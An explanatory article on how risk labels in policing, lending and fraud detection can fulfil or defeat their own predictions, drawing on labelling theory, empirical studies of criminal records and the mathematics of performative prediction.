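# Self-fulfilling risk labels in automated policing, credit and fraud detection

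## How a risk label can change what it predicts

A risk label is a score, flag or category that a system assigns to a person, place or transaction and that someone then acts on. Police departments have used software to select city blocks for extra patrols and people for extra attention. Lenders score loan applicants on their chance of defaulting, while card issuers score payments and welfare agencies score claimants for possible fraud. These labels are meant to change what people do, which makes it hard to judge afterwards whether they were accurate. If police send officers to a street because software forecasts burglary there, the officers may deter burglars, provoke trouble, or record burglaries that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Sociologists were debating these possibilities decades before anyone automated such forecasts.

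### Merton's bank run

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, and a large part of its assets is liquid. One Wednesday its president notices factory workers in line at the tellers' windows, though their payday is Saturday. They have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent and are taking out their money. The line alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent, as the rumour had claimed.

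Robert K. Merton, an American sociologist, defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that brings about new behaviour, which then makes the definition come true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He was especially bothered that someone whose false rumour causes a bank to close can cite the closure as proof of having been right all along. He called the result a "reign of error".

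Merton's main subject was race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and many kinds of jobs, thousands did take strikebreaking work, which the unionists counted as evidence for their claim. Merton concluded that the exclusion came first, because Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

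Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, used that kind of check to define a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and therefore teaches the pupil differently, which causes the pupil to do well. This counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if a different belief would have led to a different result. If the pupil would have done just as well under a teacher who expected little, the first teacher merely predicted correctly.

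To be self-fulfilling, a risk label has to become true, not just be believed. If a bank flags an honest customer's transfer as fraud and freezes the account, the customer may miss a rent payment and staff may believe in the fraud for months, but the customer still hasn't committed any. Biggs excludes confirmation bias for the same reason, since a teacher's belief that a pupil is a high achiever is self-fulfilling only if the pupil becomes one. The belief also has to cause the action. Biggs doubts that one of Merton's own examples meets this condition, because white Americans' belief in Black intellectual inferiority may have been a rationalization for unequal schools and not the reason for them. Similarly, a crime forecast changes nothing on a street that officers would have patrolled anyway.

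Merton's prophecy starts out false, which suits a rumour better than a score. One borrower's behaviour can't refute a model that gives the borrower a 10% chance of default. With scores it is more useful to compare the same case with and without the label. Say the borrower would default with probability 10% at the ordinary interest rate and 14% at the rate the lender charges people with that score. The label has then added 4 percentage points, and the prediction is self-fulfilling to that extent, even though most such borrowers repay. (Biggs would also require that somebody involved misreads the sequence and takes the belief for a simple reflection of reality. A lender and a borrower who both know perfectly well that high rates cause defaults would fall outside that definition, but the borrower would be no better off.)

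### Labelling theory and the amplification spiral

A label can also change how a person sees themselves, which was not a factor in Merton's bank example. Labelling theory is the view in criminology that being officially marked as deviant can lead a person to offend more. Frank Tannenbaum, an early exponent, wrote in the 1930s about the arrest of children. He argued that an arrest singles the child out, adults begin to treat the child as a criminal, and the child comes to share their opinion. Tannenbaum called this the "dramatization of evil" and thought the remedy was to refuse to dramatize it.

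The American sociologist Edwin Lemert distinguished primary from secondary deviation, and later writers relied on this distinction. As Stanley Cohen (1972) explains it in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, primary deviation is rule-breaking that can have many causes and doesn't change how a person sees themselves. Secondary deviation begins when the person uses deviance, or a role based on it, to cope with how others have reacted. For example, a teenager's occasional shoplifting is primary deviation. It becomes secondary if an arrest leads to expulsion from school, old friends drift away, and the teenager joins others in the same position and steals as part of that life. Lemert did not think this change was automatic. People can ignore a label, explain it away or pretend to accept it.

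Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) made labelling theory famous with a different kind of claim, that social groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people. This is partly a point about definition, because who counts as an offender depends on whom the authorities choose to pursue. It would hold even if no labelled person ever changed their behaviour. Lemert's claim is causal, and evidence could disprove it.

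In *Social Deviance* (1964), the British criminologist Leslie Wilkins described the causal version as a spiral, using the language of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In Cohen's account of the sequence, a group does something unusual or mildly deviant, perhaps only dressing oddly. Others decide that the behaviour deserves attention and punish it. The punishment isolates the group and alienates its members from conventional society. They come to see themselves as more deviant, band together with people in a similar position, and deviate further. This brings more punishment, and the sequence starts again from a higher level of deviance. Wilkins emphasised information, because most people know such groups only through stereotyped reports and react to the stereotype.

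The standard example is Notting Hill, in west London. Jock Young, a British sociologist, studied drug users there between 1967 and 1969, when the district was poor, heavily immigrant and the centre of the city's hippie scene. In *El pánico moral* (2009), the Spanish version of a later retrospective, Young recalls that the public alarm was less about cannabis than about the people who smoked it and their open hedonism. Newspapers fed the alarm, which put pressure on police and magistrates. In *The Drugtakers* (1971), he argued that police action then changed the users. It cut them off from ordinary society and made it harder for them to return, and their drug taking became more secretive and more important to them as a sign of their difference. In *See also Young, 1971*, McLaughlin (2014) quotes Young's phrase for the result, the translation "of fantasy into reality", and adds that press coverage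 also contributed by showing would-be hippies how to dress, think and behave.

Young closely observed one district and measured the panic in a way he himself calls rather rudimentary. This evidence can show how users lived under police pressure, but not how much drug use would have grown without that pressure. Cohen, who used Wilkins's model, acknowledged that amplification need not occur, that Wilkins had not explained why one step should lead to the next, and that nobody had established the sequence empirically.

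A rise in arrests is also ambiguous. *Good Moral Panics* (Panchev, 2013) summarises Young's account, in which statistics seemed to show an alarming rise in drug abuse, police forces set up drug squads, and drug arrests went up. Wilkins's spiral would increase arrests, but so would a new drug squad, even if drug use stayed constant. Some labelling theorists strongly emphasised the second explanation. According to a dictionary entry on *deviance amplification*, Jason Ditton's *Controlology* (1979) tried to extend Wilkins's model so that control could operate entirely independently of crime. By contrast, McLaughlin reports that by 1984 Young and John Lea were attacking fellow radicals who treated the rising crime rate as a fabrication of police and press, because working-class people really were the victims of much of that crime.

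### Deterrence, the rival prediction

Deterrence theory predicts the opposite result from the same police action. People weigh what they would gain from an offence against the expected penalty, which depends on both the chance of capture and the severity of the punishment. If someone would gain $100 from a theft and the penalty is $500, a 10% chance of capture makes the expected penalty $50. At 30%, it is $150, which is more than the gain. A label that brings more checks to a place raises the chance of capture there, so offending should fall. Someone who has already been punished may also rate the risk higher the next time.

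Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe a model in which an inspector has too few resources to cover every site. Incidents increase at sites that get no inspection and fall at the others in proportion to the amount of inspection. Pagan and colleagues assume this response to inspection, so the model illustrates deterrence but is not evidence for it.

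When deterrence works, it makes the prediction false. Merton mentioned this case only in a footnote, calling it the "suicidal prophecy". It makes forecasts hard to check, because a successful intervention looks like a forecasting error. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give a medical example in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction then counts as a false alarm, and a later model trained on such cases may underestimate the risk for similar patients.

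Labelling theory and deterrence theory can both be right about the same patrol. The sight of officers may keep fifty people from trying car doors, while another person loses a job after an arrest for something trivial and becomes more likely to commit a serious crime. Researchers can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, so they have had to measure it.

### Outcomes, detection and missing outcomes

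The argument over Young's arrests shows why it helps to distinguish the effects a label can have. An outcome effect is a change in what people do or in what happens to them. Examples include Lemert's secondary deviation, deterrence, and loan default caused by a high interest rate. A detection effect is a change in how much of a behaviour people find and record, while the behaviour itself stays the same.

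To illustrate the detection effect, suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, including 50 offenders. Checks catch 20% of the offenders in Group A and 60% in Group B, so the records hold 10 offenders from Group A and 30 from Group B. Group B appears to offend three times as much, although the true rate is 5% in both groups. The mistake is easy to make because every record is correct, and the error lies only in using the records to compare the groups. Pagan and colleagues raise this objection to using arrests as a stand-in for the risk of committing a crime, if police are much more likely to arrest members of some groups for certain crimes.

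A detection effect can also hide an outcome effect in the opposite direction. Suppose the heavier checking in Group B deters some people and its offenders fall from 50 to 40. Checks at 60% still find 24 of them, more than double the 10 found in Group A, even though Group B now offends less. To see the improvement, an analyst needs a measure that doesn't depend on where the checks go, such as a victim survey or equally thorough checks on people picked at random from both groups.

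Sometimes the action leaves no outcome to observe. A lender who turns down 20 of 100 applicants never learns how many of the 20 would have defaulted. The lender's books would look the same whether the number was 2 or 18. These are missing outcomes, because the decision prevented them from happening. The undetected offenders in Group A, by contrast, did offend, and a better search might still find them. The lender can learn about the rejected applicants only by lending to some of them or by drawing on evidence from elsewhere. A card issuer who blocks a payment has a similar problem, because the purchase fails whether an honest customer or a thief attempted it.

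### From a single decision to a feedback loop

None of these effects has to repeat. If a lender charges a borrower a higher rate and the borrower defaults because of it, the prediction has fulfilled itself. But if the default never reaches the data that the lender uses to build or test its scoring model, it doesn't affect the next applicant's score. A feedback loop exists only when the results of acting on labels enter the data used to compute later labels. Pagan and colleagues likewise write that a decision that changes an outcome closes a loop only if somebody reuses the outcome. The bank run contains a loop of a sort, because each withdrawal lengthens the queue that the next depositor uses to judge the bank.

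A feedback loop does not always widen a disparity. Suppose that the agency checking Groups A and B divides next year's checks in proportion to the offenders it found this year, and that doubling the checks doubles the offenders caught. It found offenders in a ratio of one to three, the same ratio as its checks (20% to 60%). It therefore repeats the same checks and gets the same records every year, so the disparity persists without growing. If the agency instead moves some checks each year to whichever group has more recorded offenders, Group A eventually gets no checks and disappears from the records. Neglect can reinforce itself like this without any software. The criminologists Mark Button and Martin Tunley have argued that this happens with fraud in Britain, where scarce resources lead to few prosecutions, which leave officials believing that fraud is a small problem.

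Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part of the decision process a decision affects. In their sequence, a person comes forward, some of the person's real characteristics are recorded as features, and the person receives a prediction and then a decision. The model may later retrain on the person's outcome. Their classification does not use the three effects described here, and some of the matches in the last column are approximate.

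| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Nearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Members of a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college | Missing outcomes |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics or behaviour | Incidents fall at inspected sites | Outcome effect |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics that the model uses | A credit score rises after a borrower repays | Detection effect, if the feature is something like a count of past arrests |
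| Model | Which cases enter the data for retraining | Police record crime where they patrol; lenders see repayment only on loans they grant | Detection effect in policing, missing outcomes in lending |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Outcome effect |

Several loops can run at once, and which ones do depends on what the decisions cause, so the scheme alone isn't enough to tell which are operating in a given police department or bank. Loops are not always harmful. In a recommender system that Pagan and colleagues simulated, the model at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, and a feature loop removed the error over time as users' clicks came in. The literature covers the loops unevenly. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and listed only one under the outcome loop, which is the closest of the five to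 Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

Policing and lending share a row in the table because in both the decision determines which cases yield data, but a high-risk label increases data collection in policing and prevents it in lending. Police send more officers to streets labeled high-risk, so apart from the crimes that the public reports, they gather their evidence mostly in places they have flagged. Lenders reject applicants with that label and gather their evidence from the people they have not flagged. Police are therefore least likely to discover that they wrongly rated a street safe, and lenders are least likely to discover that they wrongly rated an applicant a bad risk.

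## Whether an official label raises later offending

People with criminal records commit more crime than people without them. This would be true even if the records had no effect, because courts give them to people who have already offended. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers need to compare two groups that behaved alike, only one of which was labelled. In all the studies that come closest to this, police, prosecutors or judges applied the labels without software.

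A Florida law almost creates such groups. When a judge sentences someone to probation for a felony (a serious crime), the judge may withhold the formal conviction. The person still serves the probation but keeps all civil rights and can lawfully deny having a felony conviction for that offence. Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007), in *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, followed 95,919 people who received probation between 2000 and 2002. Those with the formal conviction were significantly more likely to get another felony conviction within two years. The gap was wider for women, white people and those with no conviction before the age of 30. According to a Florida State University press release, *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*, judges withheld the conviction in about 60% of cases, and 19% of the whole sample reoffended.

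The judges chose whom to spare, which could bias the comparison. Of two burglars with the same history, a judge might spare the one with a steady job and a supportive family, who was less likely to reoffend anyway. Chiricos and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of the offenders and their counties, but Mueller-Smith and Schnepel argue in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (2020) that the estimates may still be biased.

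### Randomised trials with juveniles

Random assignment removes the official's choice from the comparison. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, covers 29 trials with 7,304 juveniles whose current cases had not yet been decided in court. Some went through the juvenile justice system as usual, and the others were diverted, or kept out of it. In 15 trials diversion came with services such as family counselling, and in 14 the juveniles went home without services, sometimes after a talking-to. All but two of the trials took place in the United States, and about three quarters dated from before 1990.

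The review measures effects in standard deviations so that it can combine trials with different outcomes. At the first follow-up, after 10 to 11 months on average, processing had increased the share of juveniles who reoffended by 0.11 standard deviations. Chance could explain this, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.02 to an increase of 0.24. At the longest follow-up, only a couple of months later on average, the increase was 0.15 and statistically significant. If 40% of the diverted juveniles reoffended, an effect of that size would mean that about 47% of the processed juveniles did. In the seven trials that also counted offences per person, processing increased the count by 0.23 standard deviations, which was also statistically significant.

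It is less clear that the label caused the harm. Processing increased reoffending by 0.16 in trials that compared it with services, but by only 0.04 in trials that compared it with release, and neither increase was statistically significant. Twelve of the trials were run by Michigan State University researchers who had developed their own diversion programme, with behavioural contracts and advocates for the child. The average increase was 0.20 in their trials and 0.03 in the others. Some of the harm attributed to processing may therefore be the benefit of good counselling in the comparison group. On the other hand, the trials rarely reported what happened to the processed juveniles. If courts dismissed most of the cases, many of these juveniles were only weakly labelled.

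One result contradicts labelling theory, which implies that a first label should do the most harm. In the three trials restricted to first-time offenders, processing reduced reoffending by 0.31, though the reduction was not significant. In trials where more than two thirds of the juveniles had earlier offences, processing increased reoffending by 0.29. These subgroups are small, and larger studies of adults found the opposite pattern.

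### Similar defendants in Texas and Massachusetts

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has a diversion arrangement much like Florida's. A defendant admits guilt and serves a period of community supervision, and if they complete it successfully, the judge dismisses the case without a conviction. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel used two abrupt changes in the chance of diversion. In September 1994, a reform of the penal code cut the diversion rate by 24 percentage points for certain drug and property offences. In November 2007, voters unexpectedly rejected a plan to expand the jail, and the diversion rate for low-risk defendants rose by 18 points. People charged just before each date closely resembled those charged just after it.

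Each change altered the result for only some defendants, so its effect on them is estimated by dividing the difference in later crime across the whole group by the share affected. For example, if an 18-point rise in the diversion rate caused the group's reconviction rate to fall by 4.5 points, the extra diversions lowered reconviction by 25 points among the people who got them. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel used this method and found that diversion reduced first-time felony defendants' chance of any new conviction over ten years by about 45%, and their number of new convictions by 75%. The estimates from the two changes were similar, although one made diversion more common and the other made it less common.

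This is the best evidence about the effect of the conviction itself, because the punishment hardly differed. Defendants who missed out on diversion in 1994 mostly got a conviction plus the same kind of supervision, and they spent no more time in jail or prison over the next five years. Diverted defendants can still be convicted of the original offence if they break the rules, and this threat may deter new crimes, but it probably doesn't fully explain the benefits. The benefits lasted at least ten years, while completed agreements lasted less than three on average, and defendants whose cases were dismissed benefited just as much without facing the threat.

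*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) studied a much milder label. In Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston, a prosecutor decides at the first court hearing whether to go ahead with a misdemeanour, a lesser offence such as trespassing or petty theft. If the case goes ahead, the defendant gets a state record of the charge, even without a conviction. Supervisors assign prosecutors to courtrooms by availability, so defendants get a strict or lenient prosecutor largely by luck. Prosecutors near the two extremes of leniency differed by 17 percentage points in the share of cases they dropped, compared with an average share of 20%.

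Agan and colleagues used this chance assignment of prosecutors to analyse 67,060 nonviolent cases from 2004 to 2018. For defendants whom some prosecutors would pursue and others would not, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, from about 55% to about 26%. The reduction was still present after six years. These defendants made up only about a tenth of the sample, and the result provides little evidence about people whom every prosecutor would pursue or every prosecutor would let go.

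The county's files also lacked the prosecutor's name in 67% of otherwise eligible cases. Agan and colleagues filled many of the gaps using patterns in who was working in each court that day or week, and got estimates between 27 and 31 points. They found a similar benefit after a new district attorney made it the default not to prosecute such offences. Reported crime in the county did not appear to rise, which is some reassurance that the leniency did not encourage other people to offend.

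### New arrests and self-reported offences

New complaints, the reconvictions in Florida and Texas, and most outcomes in the juvenile trials are recorded only if someone notices an offence and acts on it. Closer police attention to people with records could therefore produce a detection effect, which these measures alone cannot distinguish from an outcome effect. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel show that jail bookings followed the same pattern as convictions, which suggests that prosecutors did not produce the result by handling diverted defendants differently. But bookings also depend on police attention, because an officer has to make an arrest first.

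*Under the radar or under arrest* (2019) examines adolescent boys' first contact with the juvenile justice system. Some interventions were associated with less offending afterwards, yet contact with the system still predicted further contact. Someone judging the interventions by arrests alone could have concluded that boys were getting worse when they were improving.

Agan and colleagues checked for this problem by separating arrests according to how much choice officers have. An officer can more easily overlook someone drinking on a corner than an assault that a victim has reported. Prosecution had larger effects on arrests where officers had less discretion, whereas closer policing alone should mainly have increased arrests where they had more. Closer policing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though this comparison does not measure how much of the 29 points came from it.

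Self-reports measure offending without relying on the police, but only five of the juvenile trials provided usable ones. On average, processed juveniles reported 0.15 standard deviations more offending, but the confidence interval included zero. Four of the trials found increases of 0.23 to 0.32 standard deviations. The fifth found a large decrease, but its design had broken down because the researchers assigned juveniles to groups before the families had agreed to take part, and then lost many of them. In one of the Australian trials, official records showed processed juveniles reoffending less while their self-reports leaned towards more, so records can apparently err in either direction.

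*Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?* (Motz, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) also relied on self-reports, from 1,903 British twins born in 1994 and 1995. At 18, the twins privately answered questions on a computer about 13 kinds of misbehaviour over the past year, from truancy and lying to robbery, and reported about two kinds on average. Motz and colleagues compared twins within the same family, which removes the influence of a shared upbringing and, for identical twins, of genes. They also adjusted for differences at age 12, including earlier delinquency.

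| Official contact | Identical pairs in which only one twin had it | Extra kinds of misbehaviour, all twins | Extra kinds, identical twins only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night in police custody, jail or prison | 26 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| An anti-social behaviour order | 6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| A police caution or conviction before age 17 | 29 | 0.7 | 0.7 (not significant) |

Britain's now-abolished anti-social behaviour order was among the purest public labels any government has devised. It was a civil order, often prompted by complaints from neighbours, and officially it was not a punishment, but it could ban a teenager from certain places, and breaking it could lead to prosecution. It has the largest estimate in the table, but that estimate depends on six pairs of identical twins.

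A bigger problem is that the misbehaviour may have come first for some of the twins, who were asked only whether they had ever received an order or spent a night in custody. Only the official records have dates that show which came first, and they give the smallest effect. Even with those records, measurements at age 12 cannot correct for differences that arose later. For example, a boy who fell in with a rough crowd at 14 while his brother did not would be more likely both to get a caution at 15 and to be stealing at 18.

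*Challenging assumptions* (Nedelec and Silver, 2018), a similar American twin study, found no association between contact with the justice system and later crime. It had about half as many pairs and covered milder events, such as police stops and arrests. It measured these events at least six years before the outcome, so a short-lived effect could have faded.

### Drunk driving, where the harsher category reduced reoffending

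In Washington State, a driver with a blood-alcohol content above 0.08 is legally drunk, and one above 0.15 falls into an aggravated category with heavier penalties. A driver who blows 0.081 has drunk almost the same amount as one who blows 0.079. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared drivers just above and just below these thresholds, using data from between 1999 and 2011 (University of Oregon, *Oregon study*, 2015).

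Drivers above the first threshold were up to 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend, a reduction of 17%. Crossing the second threshold brought a further drop of 1 percentage point, or 9%. Extra police attention to these drivers would have added to their recorded offences, so it can't explain the reductions.

Hansen's study and the Texas study measured the effects of different things. In Harris County, the punishment stayed nearly the same and the conviction record varied. At the 0.15 threshold, drivers on both sides were already over the ordinary limit, and the main difference was how severely the law treated them. The seemingly conflicting findings can both hold if tougher penalties deter people while a lasting record makes it harder for them to lead a law-abiding life.

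The penalties may also reduce reoffending without making drivers any less willing to drive drunk. A driver with a suspended licence may drive less for a while, and so have fewer chances to drive drunk. Agan and colleagues consider studies of driving penalties of limited relevance to their own because driving violations do not generally create criminal records. That argument applies better to speeding than to drunk driving, which is a crime in Washington State. A drunk-driving conviction quite possibly harms a person's job prospects less than a conviction for theft or drugs, but Hansen's comparison of reoffending rates can't show whether it does.

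Some evidence also suggests that sparing drunk drivers a conviction can help. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, gives a "Promising" rating to a Pennsylvania scheme that diverts first-time offenders, partly to protect them from the label.

### From the label to the next offence

Lost work is the best-documented channel. In the 1994 Harris County sample, diversion raised the share of people in work in a given quarter by 18 percentage points and increased earnings over ten years by $85,365, or 93%. Many of the extra jobs were in industries that are hard to enter with a criminal record. The employment results in the 2007 sample were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Staying out of trouble also makes it easier to keep a job, so although the Texas results show that a conviction reduces employment and increases crime, they don't establish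 how much of the extra crime came from lost work.

In both court studies, the effect depended on whether the defendant already had a record. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found no comparable benefit of diversion for repeat offenders. In Suffolk County, dropping the case cut the chance of a new complaint by 81% for defendants with no previous record and had no clear effect on the rest. Prosecuted cases took 185 days on average to resolve, but this difference between defendants is evidence against disruption as the main cause, because hearings and meetings with lawyers should disrupt the lives of repeat defendants too. Prison can't explain much of the effect either, since only about 3% of prosecuted defendants were sentenced to incarceration.

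Agan and colleagues conclude that people who acquire a first record have less to lose from further crime, particularly in the job market. That is plausible, but a first record could equally be the one that changes how people see themselves, and none of the six main studies measured self-image. The closest evidence comes from a study of girls, summarised in ACAMH's *Police contact during adolescence can delay female psychosocial maturation*, in which police contact predicted lower self-control and personal responsibility a year later. Rising self-control also predicted less police contact, so the influence may run in both directions, and girls can lose self-control without coming to see themselves as criminals.

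In Suffolk County, the gap in new complaints opened within three months of the hearing, which raises a further doubt. Agan and colleagues suggest that some defendants may have changed their behaviour as soon as they knew they had a record. But three months is a short time for lost jobs to push many people into crime, and police could start paying closer attention at once.

### Scores that people never see

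Nearly everyone in these studies knew about their label, and other people could often find out. With a score inside a police computer, only the officers who use it may know. People who don't know about the score can't come to see themselves as the kind of person it describes, and employers can't reject applicants over a score they can't see. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a higher risk of capture won't put people off until they notice the extra checks. The Texas and Massachusetts estimates, and Hansen's, therefore don't transfer to a secret score.

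The remaining effect comes from what officials do with the score. If officers visit a person's home because of it, as happened in Chicago and Pasco County, Florida, the person learns that the police consider them a threat, and the neighbours may learn this too. If police stop the person more often, some of those stops will lead to charges that would not otherwise have been brought, which courts and some employers can see.

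Suppose police use a score to pick 1,000 people for extra checks, and this leads to 100 additional prosecutions for minor offences. If each prosecution had the same effect as in Suffolk County, about 29 more of the 1,000 people would face a new complaint within two years, an increase of about 3 percentage points on top of the 100 original charges. The real number could be lower, because the Suffolk estimate applies only to borderline cases, or higher if most of the people prosecuted had no previous record. A department that judged the score by counting later charges would record all 129 cases as successful predictions.

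## The mathematics of predictions that change their own outcomes

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, Herbert Simon answered this argument in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. They showed that a published forecast can alter the outcome and still come true.

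Simon considered elections, where some voters like to back a winner. Suppose a candidate would get 30% of the vote if the published forecast were 0% and 80% if it were 100%, with the vote rising steadily in between. A forecast of 50% would lead to a vote of 55%, and a forecast of 70% would lead to 65%, but a forecast of 60% would be correct. Even if the rise weren't steady, at least one forecast would match the vote as long as the vote responded without sudden jumps, because the vote can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

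Grunberg and Modigliani, who applied the argument to prices, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. A risk score that nobody acts on is private in this sense. Their argument guarantees that an accurate public forecast exists, but it provides no method for finding one, and there may be several. An accurate forecast can also be harmful. A candidate correctly forecast to get 60% of the vote might have got 45% without the forecast.

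### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and gave the field its name. Standard theory assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution, so developers can train a model on old cases and expect it to work on new ones. The paper replaces the fixed distribution with a distribution map, written D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes after someone deploys the model with those parameters. For a lender, it describes the applicants and defaults that follow from using model θ to set loan terms.

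The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Here Z is a single case, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), and E is the average over cases. The problem is difficult because θ appears twice, so a developer who adjusts the model to reduce its errors also changes the data on which it makes them.

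A model can therefore be the best in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on the data that model would produce if deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is much easier to check. A developer can deploy the model, collect data, retrain and see whether the same model comes out. To check optimality, the developer would have to know what would have happened under every model that was not deployed.

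Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of this repeated risk minimization. The developer collects data under the current model, fits a new model to them, deploys it, and starts again. A model is stable if retraining on the data collected under it produces the same model.

The basic theory also assumes that the distribution map depends only on the current model, so earlier models don't affect the data. This is a strong assumption for risk labels. In the Texas diversion study, the effects of a conviction lasted at least ten years, so a new model there would be applied to people whom earlier decisions had already changed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions that allow for delayed effects.

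### A lender that keeps retraining

Suppose a lender gives a group of similar borrowers the same forecast probability of default, θ, and charges them more interest when θ is higher. If the lender charged nothing extra for risk, 10% would default. The extra interest makes more of them default, so the default rate is 0.10 + 0.2θ. These numbers are invented, and everyone gets a loan, so there are no missing outcomes.

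The lender starts with a forecast of 10%. At the resulting interest rate, 12% of borrowers default. The lender retrains on those loans and forecasts 12%, after which 12.4% default. The process settles where the forecast equals the default rate it produces, θ = 0.10 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 12.5%.

Now suppose the lender responds to a high forecast with help, such as smaller monthly payments, and the default rate is 0.10 − 0.2θ. The forecast is then self-defeating, and successive forecasts alternate above and below 0.10/1.2, or about 0.083, before settling there.

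| Round | Forecast, if acting on it raises default | Default rate that follows | Forecast, if acting on it lowers default | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 12.4% | 8% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 12.48% | 8.4% | 8.32% |
| Stable | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.33% | 8.33% |

Both stable forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. But when interest raises default, the risk premium causes 2.5 of the 12.5 percentage points, or a fifth of the defaults. An auditor who compared forecasts with repayments would find no error. When help lowers default, the stable forecast understates the risk of withdrawing the help, because default would then return to 10%.

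The same equations could describe a detection effect, because D(θ) is a distribution of recorded data. If θ were a crime forecast and 0.10 + 0.2θ were the rate at which police record offences, retraining would still settle at 12.5%, even if the amount of crime never changed.

### When retraining settles down

In both versions of the example, each round reduces the distance from the stable forecast to a fifth of what it was. When interest raises default, for instance, the forecast is off by 2.5 points, then 0.5, then 0.1. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

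ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a large γ means the data clearly identify one best model. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small change in the data can greatly change which model fits best.

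Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero if this number is below 1. In the lending example with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.2, which gives the factor of one fifth.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions isn't met. In their simplest example, the outcome is always 0 when the forecast is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower. This would happen if police patrolled a street only when the forecast chance of burglary was at least 50%, a patrol always prevented the burglary, and a burglary always happened without one. After a burglary, the model predicts another, police patrol, and nothing happens. The retrained model then predicts no burglary, police stay away, and there is a burglary. Every forecast is wrong, and more data won't help. Simon's argument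 doesn't apply here because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses 50%.

### Two forecasts that both come true

Jumps can also create more than one stable forecast. Suppose the lender charges a low rate to borrowers with a predicted default risk of 15% or less, and a high rate to everyone else. In a group of similar borrowers, 10% would default at the low rate and 25% at the high rate. If the lender forecasts 10%, they get the low rate and 10% default, but if it forecasts 25%, they get the high rate and 25% default. Both forecasts are calibrated, and retraining changes neither.

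The first forecast determines which forecast persists. A first forecast of 14% leads to the low rate, and the next forecast is 10%. A first forecast of 16%, perhaps from data collected in a recession, leads to the high rate, and the next forecast is 25%. Merton's example of a bank is similar, because the bank is safe as long as depositors believe it is.

Calibration can also conceal unequal treatment. Suppose two groups of borrowers would respond identically to interest rates, but the lender first forecasts a default rate of 14% for one group and 16% for the other. The lender ends up charging the first group the low rate and the second the high rate. An auditor who checks calibration separately for each group will find both forecasts correct.

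Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. The lender needs other data to discover the mistake. It could offer the low rate to a random sample of the borrowers with a 25% forecast, and only 10% of the sample would default.

### Learning and steering

The two stable forecasts differ in performative risk. With squared error, the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. The average loss is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.19 for the 25% forecast, because individual outcomes are easier to predict when 10% of borrowers default than when 25% do. A lender who cared only about accuracy would therefore prefer the low rate, but would never discover this by retraining at 25%.

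Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by splitting performative risk into two parts. If φ is the current model and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. Choosing θ to make this term small is learning, the traditional subject of machine learning. The bracketed term is how much the loss changes because θ changes the data, and choosing θ to make it small is steering.

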